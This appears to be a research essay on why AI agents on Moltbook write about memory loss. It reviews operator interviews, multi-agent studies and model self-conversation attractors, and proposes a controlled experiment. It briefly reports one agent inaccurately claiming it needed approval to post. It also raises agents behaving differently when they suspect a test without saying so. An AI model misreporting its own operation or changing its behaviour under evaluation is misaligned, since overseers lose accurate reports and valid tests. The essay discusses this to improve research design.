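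But the fading was measured in average word count, not in tone or any direct measure of influence. In the first version, the average fell from 108 words in the post to 19 at depth 2 in threads started by human-influenced agents, and from 113 to 22 in threads started by autonomous agents. These similar drops suggest that replies are simply shorter than posts, whoever starts the thread. The revised averages don't fit the curves well either. In autonomous threads, the average was 67 words in the post and 68 at depth 1, although a half-life of 0.72 implies a steep drop.

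The 34% and 12% therefore only illustrate how an operator's influence might fade. There is better reason to think that an operator can set the tone of the opening post but not of the replies, because the operator's files and instructions load only in that operator's agent. An agent that replies has its own files, a different operator and perhaps a different model, and it receives only the finished post.

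Most of an operator's influence on the replies must therefore pass through the text of the post in a single step. About 95% of comments answer the post directly, so even if the half-life did apply to tone, the average comment would keep about 33% of that influence. The platform-wide sentiment matrix is more useful for estimating the effect on tone. Its negative and neutral rows suggest that an operator who dictates a distressed post instead of a neutral one might get at most about 12 more negative replies per hundred, assuming the post's tone causes the whole difference between the rows.

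An operator with several agents could also publish a despairing post through one and have the others reply with consolation. Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Lai and colleagues found an X account name on 97% of agent profiles, so a researcher can remove replies from agents that share an owner with the agent that posted. This won't catch an operator with several X accounts. Li found that 31% of owner accounts had no followers, and people may have opened some of these only to register agents.

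It is also unclear whether human-directed posts attract more replies. In the first version, autonomous agents' threads averaged more comments (24.8 compared with 21.8), but in the revision, human-influenced agents' threads averaged more (24.3 compared with 14.7).

### Agents that need no dictation

The best evidence against the idea that people wrote most of the reflective posts is Alexander's own agent, which wrote like the others when he asked it to take part. But this is only one agent, and Alexander judged the resemblance. His request was also a light form of seeding, because it exposed the agent to such posts.

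He also argues that people can't have typed everything, because comments arrived too quickly. Platformer finds this persuasive and also points to Claude's tendency to drift into talk of consciousness, since Claude runs many of the agents. But people could still have directed the comments, since one person with a script can publish tens of thousands in a day. The models' habits are the stronger argument, because they explain why the subject is so common without assuming that thousands of operators chose it.

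Alexander nevertheless warns that "any particularly interesting post might be human-initiated", which fits the other evidence. Models probably wrote most of the ordinary replies in memory threads. The few posts that became famous deserve more suspicion, because people had more to gain from writing them.

### What operators say they do

Lai and colleagues are the only researchers here who asked operators directly. They wanted to know why some agents keep producing varied posts while most become repetitive. They collected 13.5 million posts and comments from 27 January to 15 June 2026, turned each into an embedding, and scored agents on three measures:

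- How much an agent's texts from one week differ from one another.
- How far its texts are from the most similar texts by other agents.
- How far its texts are from the most similar human texts on Reddit.

Agents were much less varied than people. On the first measure, identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Agents averaged 0.49 and Reddit users 0.79. Agents' scores also fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks.

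The researchers then interviewed 11 operators by video or email. They had invited 100 operators, 50 whose agents scored high on the first two measures and 50 whose agents were more typical. All 11 were men, and eight worked in technology. A separate survey received 53 valid responses to 285 invitations, all from operators whose agents were more distinctive than most.

The operators had shaped their agents in different ways:

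- User A told his agent to write about food affordability, then broadened the subject to finance when its replies became repetitive.
- User C supplied theology, an invented religion and slug biology.
- User E avoided giving his agent a task and talked with it at length about books, culture and his own life.
- User K had his agent open with a current event, then add a historical parallel. According to the agent, software discards any draft that breaks the rules.
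- User J "didn't really care too much" what his agent said, as long as it earned karma and nobody flagged it as spam.

In the survey, 53% of operators had given their agent material of their own and 45% had given it a persona. Almost all had changed the setup at some point, and operators of more varied agents did not report doing so significantly more often than the others. The most recent change was to the model settings, tools or information sources for 39% of operators of more varied agents, compared with 6% of the others. It was to stored context, memory or reflection for 18% of operators of more varied agents, compared with 47% of the others. This second comparison is based on about 14 people, and some may have edited the memory files because the agent was already repeating itself.

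Six interviewees also passed four questions to their agents. User H's agent replied that it could not post without his approval, but User H said that it needed no approval and posted automatically every three hours. An agent's claim that it writes freely, or that its human checks every word, is therefore not good evidence of how it works.

### Do operators encourage stock memory talk?

The operators in the study mostly pushed against repetition. Asked to choose three qualities they used to judge their agent, 58.5% included originality, making it the most common choice. User C advised, "Feed it something that is not about AI", because otherwise agents end up writing about agents for other agents. An agent with slug biology in its context window has more to say than one with only a description of its own memory files.

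However, an operator who encourages open-ended reflection may get more varied writing about being an agent, rather than less of it. User E hoped for original thoughts, and his agent's texts were among the most varied on the site. The agent describes its posts as reflections on what it means to be an agent in a relationship with a human, and they were only slightly further from other agents' writing than average.

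These operators are not typical. They had kept an agent running for weeks, could be reached through X and agreed to talk about the agent. Many others probably registered an agent and left its default files unchanged, which makes talk of waking up fresh more likely. Moltbook also encouraged such talk by suggesting that agents "start a discussion about AI/agent life". Li found similar phrases in only 1.37% of posts, so the suggestion may directly explain few posts.

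Posts that matched any of Moltbook's suggestions averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for other posts, and the extra upvotes could have given them more exposure. But the other posts included far more promotion (52.5% compared with 16.6%), and many of the matching posts may date from the first days, when upvotes were higher.

Varied agents may also affect the agents around them. Lai and colleagues found that in weeks when varied agents made up a larger share of a submolt, the other agents there wrote slightly more varied posts, with a 0.34% increase in variety for each extra percentage point. The result was statistically significant in only two of six versions of the analysis, and a lively subject that week could explain both the larger share of varied agents and the more varied posts.

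Nobody has measured whether operators' choices change what agents write about memory. A researcher could take agents that have written at least one memory post and score them on the first two measures using their other posts. If operators who supply outside material steer agents away from stock comfort, the agents with high scores should write fewer replies to memory posts that would fit any post. The researcher should also compare how often the agents reply to memory posts, since an agent with plenty of other subjects to discuss may rarely join these threads.

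## Testing the causes in controlled threads

On Moltbook, an agent's model, its identity files, the replies it reads and the post's score all vary at once, so counting posts can't show which of these factors sets the tone of a memory thread. An experiment can change one and hold the others fixed. No published experiment seems to have done this with memory posts, but one team has varied agents' files and models on the live site, and others have let copies of one model talk to each other outside a forum.

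### Thirteen agents on the live site

For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Sarah Wilson and four colleagues at Columbia University ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. A timer woke each agent about every 20 minutes, which gave roughly 400 sessions per agent. One agent, the control, kept OpenClaw's default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other twelve each changed one layer of the setup:

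- Four had a new SOUL.md. For example, the file for Oracle called for rare, confident statements, and the file for Contrarian called for debate.
- Four ran on another language model (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4 or Qwen 3.6 Plus).
- Four had new operating rules in a file named AGENTS.md, with high or low autonomy and with or without memory.

| Layer | Words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Submolts visited |
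|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Personality | 9 to 261 | 3.2 to 32.7 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 13.6 to 20.2 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules | 66 to 93 | 4.8 to 7.0 | 4 to 11 |

The abstract calls personality the dominant influence, and personality produced the widest range in comment length and disagreement. But the paper concludes that no layer dominates on every measure, since operating rules produced the widest range of submolts. The ranges also depend on how extreme each change was. An agent told to speak rarely will write short comments, but that doesn't show that a milder character file would matter more than the choice of model.

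The comparison is further limited because each setup had only one agent, so nobody knows how much two identical agents would have differed. The wake-up prompts also varied. The control and personality agents were told to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", the agents on other models to "engage with the platform", and the agents with new rules to follow AGENTS.md. Only the personality agents therefore differ from the control in a single respect.

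Posts by the agents in Wilson and colleagues' study could be compared to see whether actual forgetting produces more talk about forgetting, although the study did not measure tone. Two agents, Drifter and Ghost, lost their files at each session and had instructions to treat every session as a fresh start, while two others kept logs. However, OpenClaw kept one continuous session per agent, so Drifter and Ghost may still have had earlier conversation in their context windows.

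The agents also chose which posts to answer. If Contrarian wrote gloomier replies than Mirror, the reason might be that it picked gloomier posts. To separate an agent's effect on tone from its choice of posts, experimenters have to assign the posts.

### Two copies of one model

Researchers can remove the forum by having copies of a model talk to each other. Anthropic described the best-known of these conversations in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on tests of the new models. Its researchers connected two instances of Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the two soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, Sanskrit phrases, emojis or empty messages. In 200 such conversations,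 the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript. Anthropic called the end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to settle into, and said that it had not trained the model to behave this way. The researcher who set up the pairs recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that every conversation followed much the same path.

When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before the spiritual stage.

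Later work found that the end state depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models. For *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five conversations of 60 messages for each of seven models from several developers. A language model sorted each conversation into phases, and the last two phases counted as bliss.

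| Models | Typical result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Bliss in 32% of conversations | *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Single emojis in 57% to 66% | *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to finish in 55% | *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B | Bliss within the first half | Lopez-Sola and colleagues |
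| Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mostly earlier phases | Lopez-Sola and colleagues |

The summary does not list Sonnet 4.5 among its models, though its claim that bliss disappears entirely in Claude models from version 4.5 onward seems to contradict the result for Sonnet 4.5. Haiku 4.5 is the only 4.5 model in both studies, and neither found that it usually reached bliss. The studies also use different categories. In the second, an exchange of single emojis could count as the last bliss phase.

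The most common topic also changed between generations, from consciousness in about 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations to uncertainty in about 50% of Mythos Preview's.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 policy topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with another model. Copies of the same model ended in a style characteristic of that model. The paper's main score is weak evidence for this. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies, and it exceeds 1 for every model. It would exceed 1 even if both sets of replies had the same centre, because the distance includes the spread of both sets. Repeated runs also ended in similar places, and the pattern held when the debaters had neutral roles, which is better evidence.

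When different models debated, some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The tone of a memory thread on Moltbook could likewise depend on which models reply first.

### What the pairs show about tone

The pairs had no votes, feed or audience, so a strong shared tone can develop without any of them. Each instance may return a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tone, an explanation Ko and Geiping attribute to Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. If every reply were 5% warmer than the one before, the text would be 4.3 times as warm after 30 replies as at the start. Most Moltbook comments answer the post directly, which allows only one such increase.

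A partner may not be necessary. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes experiments in which prompting a single instance to attend to its own processing reliably drew claims of experience from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Copies of one model also share tendencies, so two that drift in the same direction could be imitating each other or just continuing as each would have alone.

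Text already in the context window seems to affect later answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed six models about the world after a 60-message conversation, and the models rated the world as better, safer, more enticing and more alive than they did without the conversation. The open-ended prompt alone produced part of this shift. Most memory threads are also far shorter than 60 messages, so the effect of a few replies could be much smaller.

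None of these pairs began with a post about memory loss, and their conversations usually grew warmer, so they are poor evidence about despair. Anthropic's analysis of about 250,000 user conversations with an early version of Opus 4 is more relevant. Anthropic found signs of distress in 1,382 of them, and about 31 of those (2.24%) formed a cluster about uncertainty over the model's identity, memory limits and similar constraints.

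Anthropic also interviewed Mythos Preview about its lack of long-term memory. The answers mostly described an imbalance with users, who remember conversations that the model doesn't, and proposed a memory feature that users control. Answers about the end of a conversation varied more but rejected comparisons with death. Without a forum or a character file, this model's typical answers were more like practical advice than laments. If the same model wrote about dying when given the default SOUL.md, the file would be a likely cause.

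### A design for memory threads

The following design and its figures are illustrative. It starts with one invented post about memory loss: "Compaction took last week's notes. I can see that something was there, but not what." Replies to this post could be distressed, calm or practical.

1. The researcher builds a private copy of Moltbook's API, so that agents receive the post in the usual format and no outside agent can reply.
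2. Each thread has either no replies or five planted ones, which are all distressed, all calm or all stock comfort. Coders choose them from the public collections and match them for length. Several sets of each kind prevent one striking sentence from deciding the result.
3. In half of the threads, the API shows that the post has 400 upvotes. In the other half, it shows no score.
4. Half of the agents load the default SOUL.md. The others load a copy in which a plain list of the files that load at the start replaces the passage about waking up fresh.
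5. Ten agents answer each thread. Each starts a new session and sees the planted replies but not the other agents' answers.
6. Coders read the post and one new reply at a time, without knowing which version of the thread the agent saw.

These choices produce 16 versions of the thread (4 × 2 × 2). The model and the heartbeat instructions stay the same in all of them. Both versions of SOUL.md should keep the default advice to skip phrases such as "Great question!", since removing it could lead to more stock phrases of comfort for reasons unrelated to memory.

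The main outcome is the share of negative replies, because it can be compared with a published rate. The researcher also records the shares of escalation, equanimity, ritual consolation, practical advice and rebuffs, and uses the swap test to find replies that would fit any memory post. To detect copying directly, the researcher should put an unusual image, such as "a library that burned its own index", in some planted replies. If that image appears in new replies only when agents have seen it, they copied it from the thread.

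| Cause | Comparison | Expected result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Distressed, calm and stock-comfort threads | New replies lean toward the tone already in the thread |
| Visible score | Score shown or hidden | Agents that see the score adopt the post's tone more often |
| Identity file | Default or edited SOUL.md | The default file produces more talk of death and waking, even with no planted replies |
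| Shared model | All versions, then a second model | Tone changes little between versions but shifts with the model |

Several causes could interact. For instance, agents might echo distress only if their character file already describes forgetting in human terms. The design isolates the effect of a visible score. It does not isolate the effect of feed order, because every agent receives the same post. The design could also test whether hostility spreads. Feng and colleagues found more hostile replies after early hostile comments, but the subjects of those threads may have provoked both the comments and the replies. Planting a rebuff under a fixed post would rule out that explanation.

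### Friendliness instructions

This setup could also test Dube and colleagues' prediction that weaker friendliness instructions would lead to more fearful and fewer joyful replies to fearful posts.

The test needs two more versions of a thread with a fearful memory post, one that keeps phrases such as "Welcome them warmly" in the agent's instructions and one that removes them. Editing SOUL.md would not be enough, because Dube and colleagues trace the friendliness to the system prompt and the instructions that agents fetch from Moltbook. They also propose rewriting the identity files so that an agent has a continuous character without reading that its memory ends each session. This change corresponds to the edited SOUL.md in the main design. Testing both changes would show which has the larger effect.

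### How many replies it needs

A sample that is too small could miss a real difference. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two groups with negative shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of replies in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose the share is 29.67% in threads with distressed replies and 19.67% in threads with no replies. The first figure is the negative persistence that Ben chaabane and colleagues measured, and the second is the share in the same data after they shuffled the parents. The formula then gives about 288 replies per group. Both figures describe the whole site and compare parent texts, not planted replies, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

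The formula assumes independent replies, but replies in one thread share the same planted texts. If *m* agents answer each thread and the correlation between their replies is *r*, the sample must grow by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With ten replies per thread and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so each group needs about 806 replies, or 81 threads. The correlation is a guess, which a small trial run should replace with a measured value. Each group would need 42 threads if the correlation were 0.05 and 159 if it were 0.5. Adding threads helps more than adding replies to each thread. With five replies per thread and a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 104 threads but only about 520 replies.

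The full design has 21 threads for each of the 16 versions, or 336 threads and 3,360 replies in total. Each of the four reply conditions has 84 threads, and each score or identity-file condition has 168. This is enough to compare the conditions overall, but not to test whether one cause strengthens another. Detecting a 10-point larger effect of distressed replies under the default SOUL.md than under the edited one would take roughly four times as many threads as detecting a 10-point effect of the file itself.

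The researcher should also choose one main comparison in advance. Five independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The friendliness test needs more replies because the fear rate that Dube and colleagues published, 47.8%, excludes neutral replies. Detecting a rise to 57.8% takes about 390 non-neutral replies per group. If 68% to 76% of replies are neutral, as on Moltbook, each group needs about 1,200 to 1,600 replies in total, and more if replies in the same thread tend to be alike. Measuring fear as a share of all replies would use all the data, but the expected change would be smaller.

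### How the result could mislead

An experiment whose agents all run on one model could give a result that doesn't hold for other models. In a crowd simulation in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), alarm spread from one agent to others, and a calm minority reduced the panic slightly but did not prevent it. But the result depended on the model. One model identified the emotional cues correctly but did not sustain the spread, because it responded too little to differences in personality. An experiment on memory threads should therefore use models from at least three developers and report each model's results separately. Comparing just two conditions, distressed threads and threads with no replies, would take 162 threads per model.

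**Agents may notice the test.** A lone post on an otherwise empty forum may look like an evaluation, and an agent might then write more carefully than usual, possibly without mentioning its suspicion. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes a search for awareness of evaluation that the model does not express in its text. The private site should therefore contain ordinary posts as well, and agents should find the memory post during a normal heartbeat. Replies in the threads with no planted comments should also resemble first replies to similar posts on Moltbook. The experiment may miss a real effect if all agents become more careful, or find one that doesn't exist if the planted replies look artificial in only one condition.

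If a classifier catches 84% of negative replies but wrongly marks 8% of the others as negative, a true gap of ten points between two groups would appear as 7.6 points, and detecting it would take about 530 independent replies per group instead of 288. The 10-point gap in the example already comes from classifier labels, so the sample size calculated from it includes this loss if the researcher uses a similar classifier. Errors that differ between conditions are more serious. For example, a classifier may mislabel replies that quote distress to reject it, and these will be most common in threads with distressed replies. Human coders should therefore check a random sample from every condition so that the researcher can calculate error rates separately for each.
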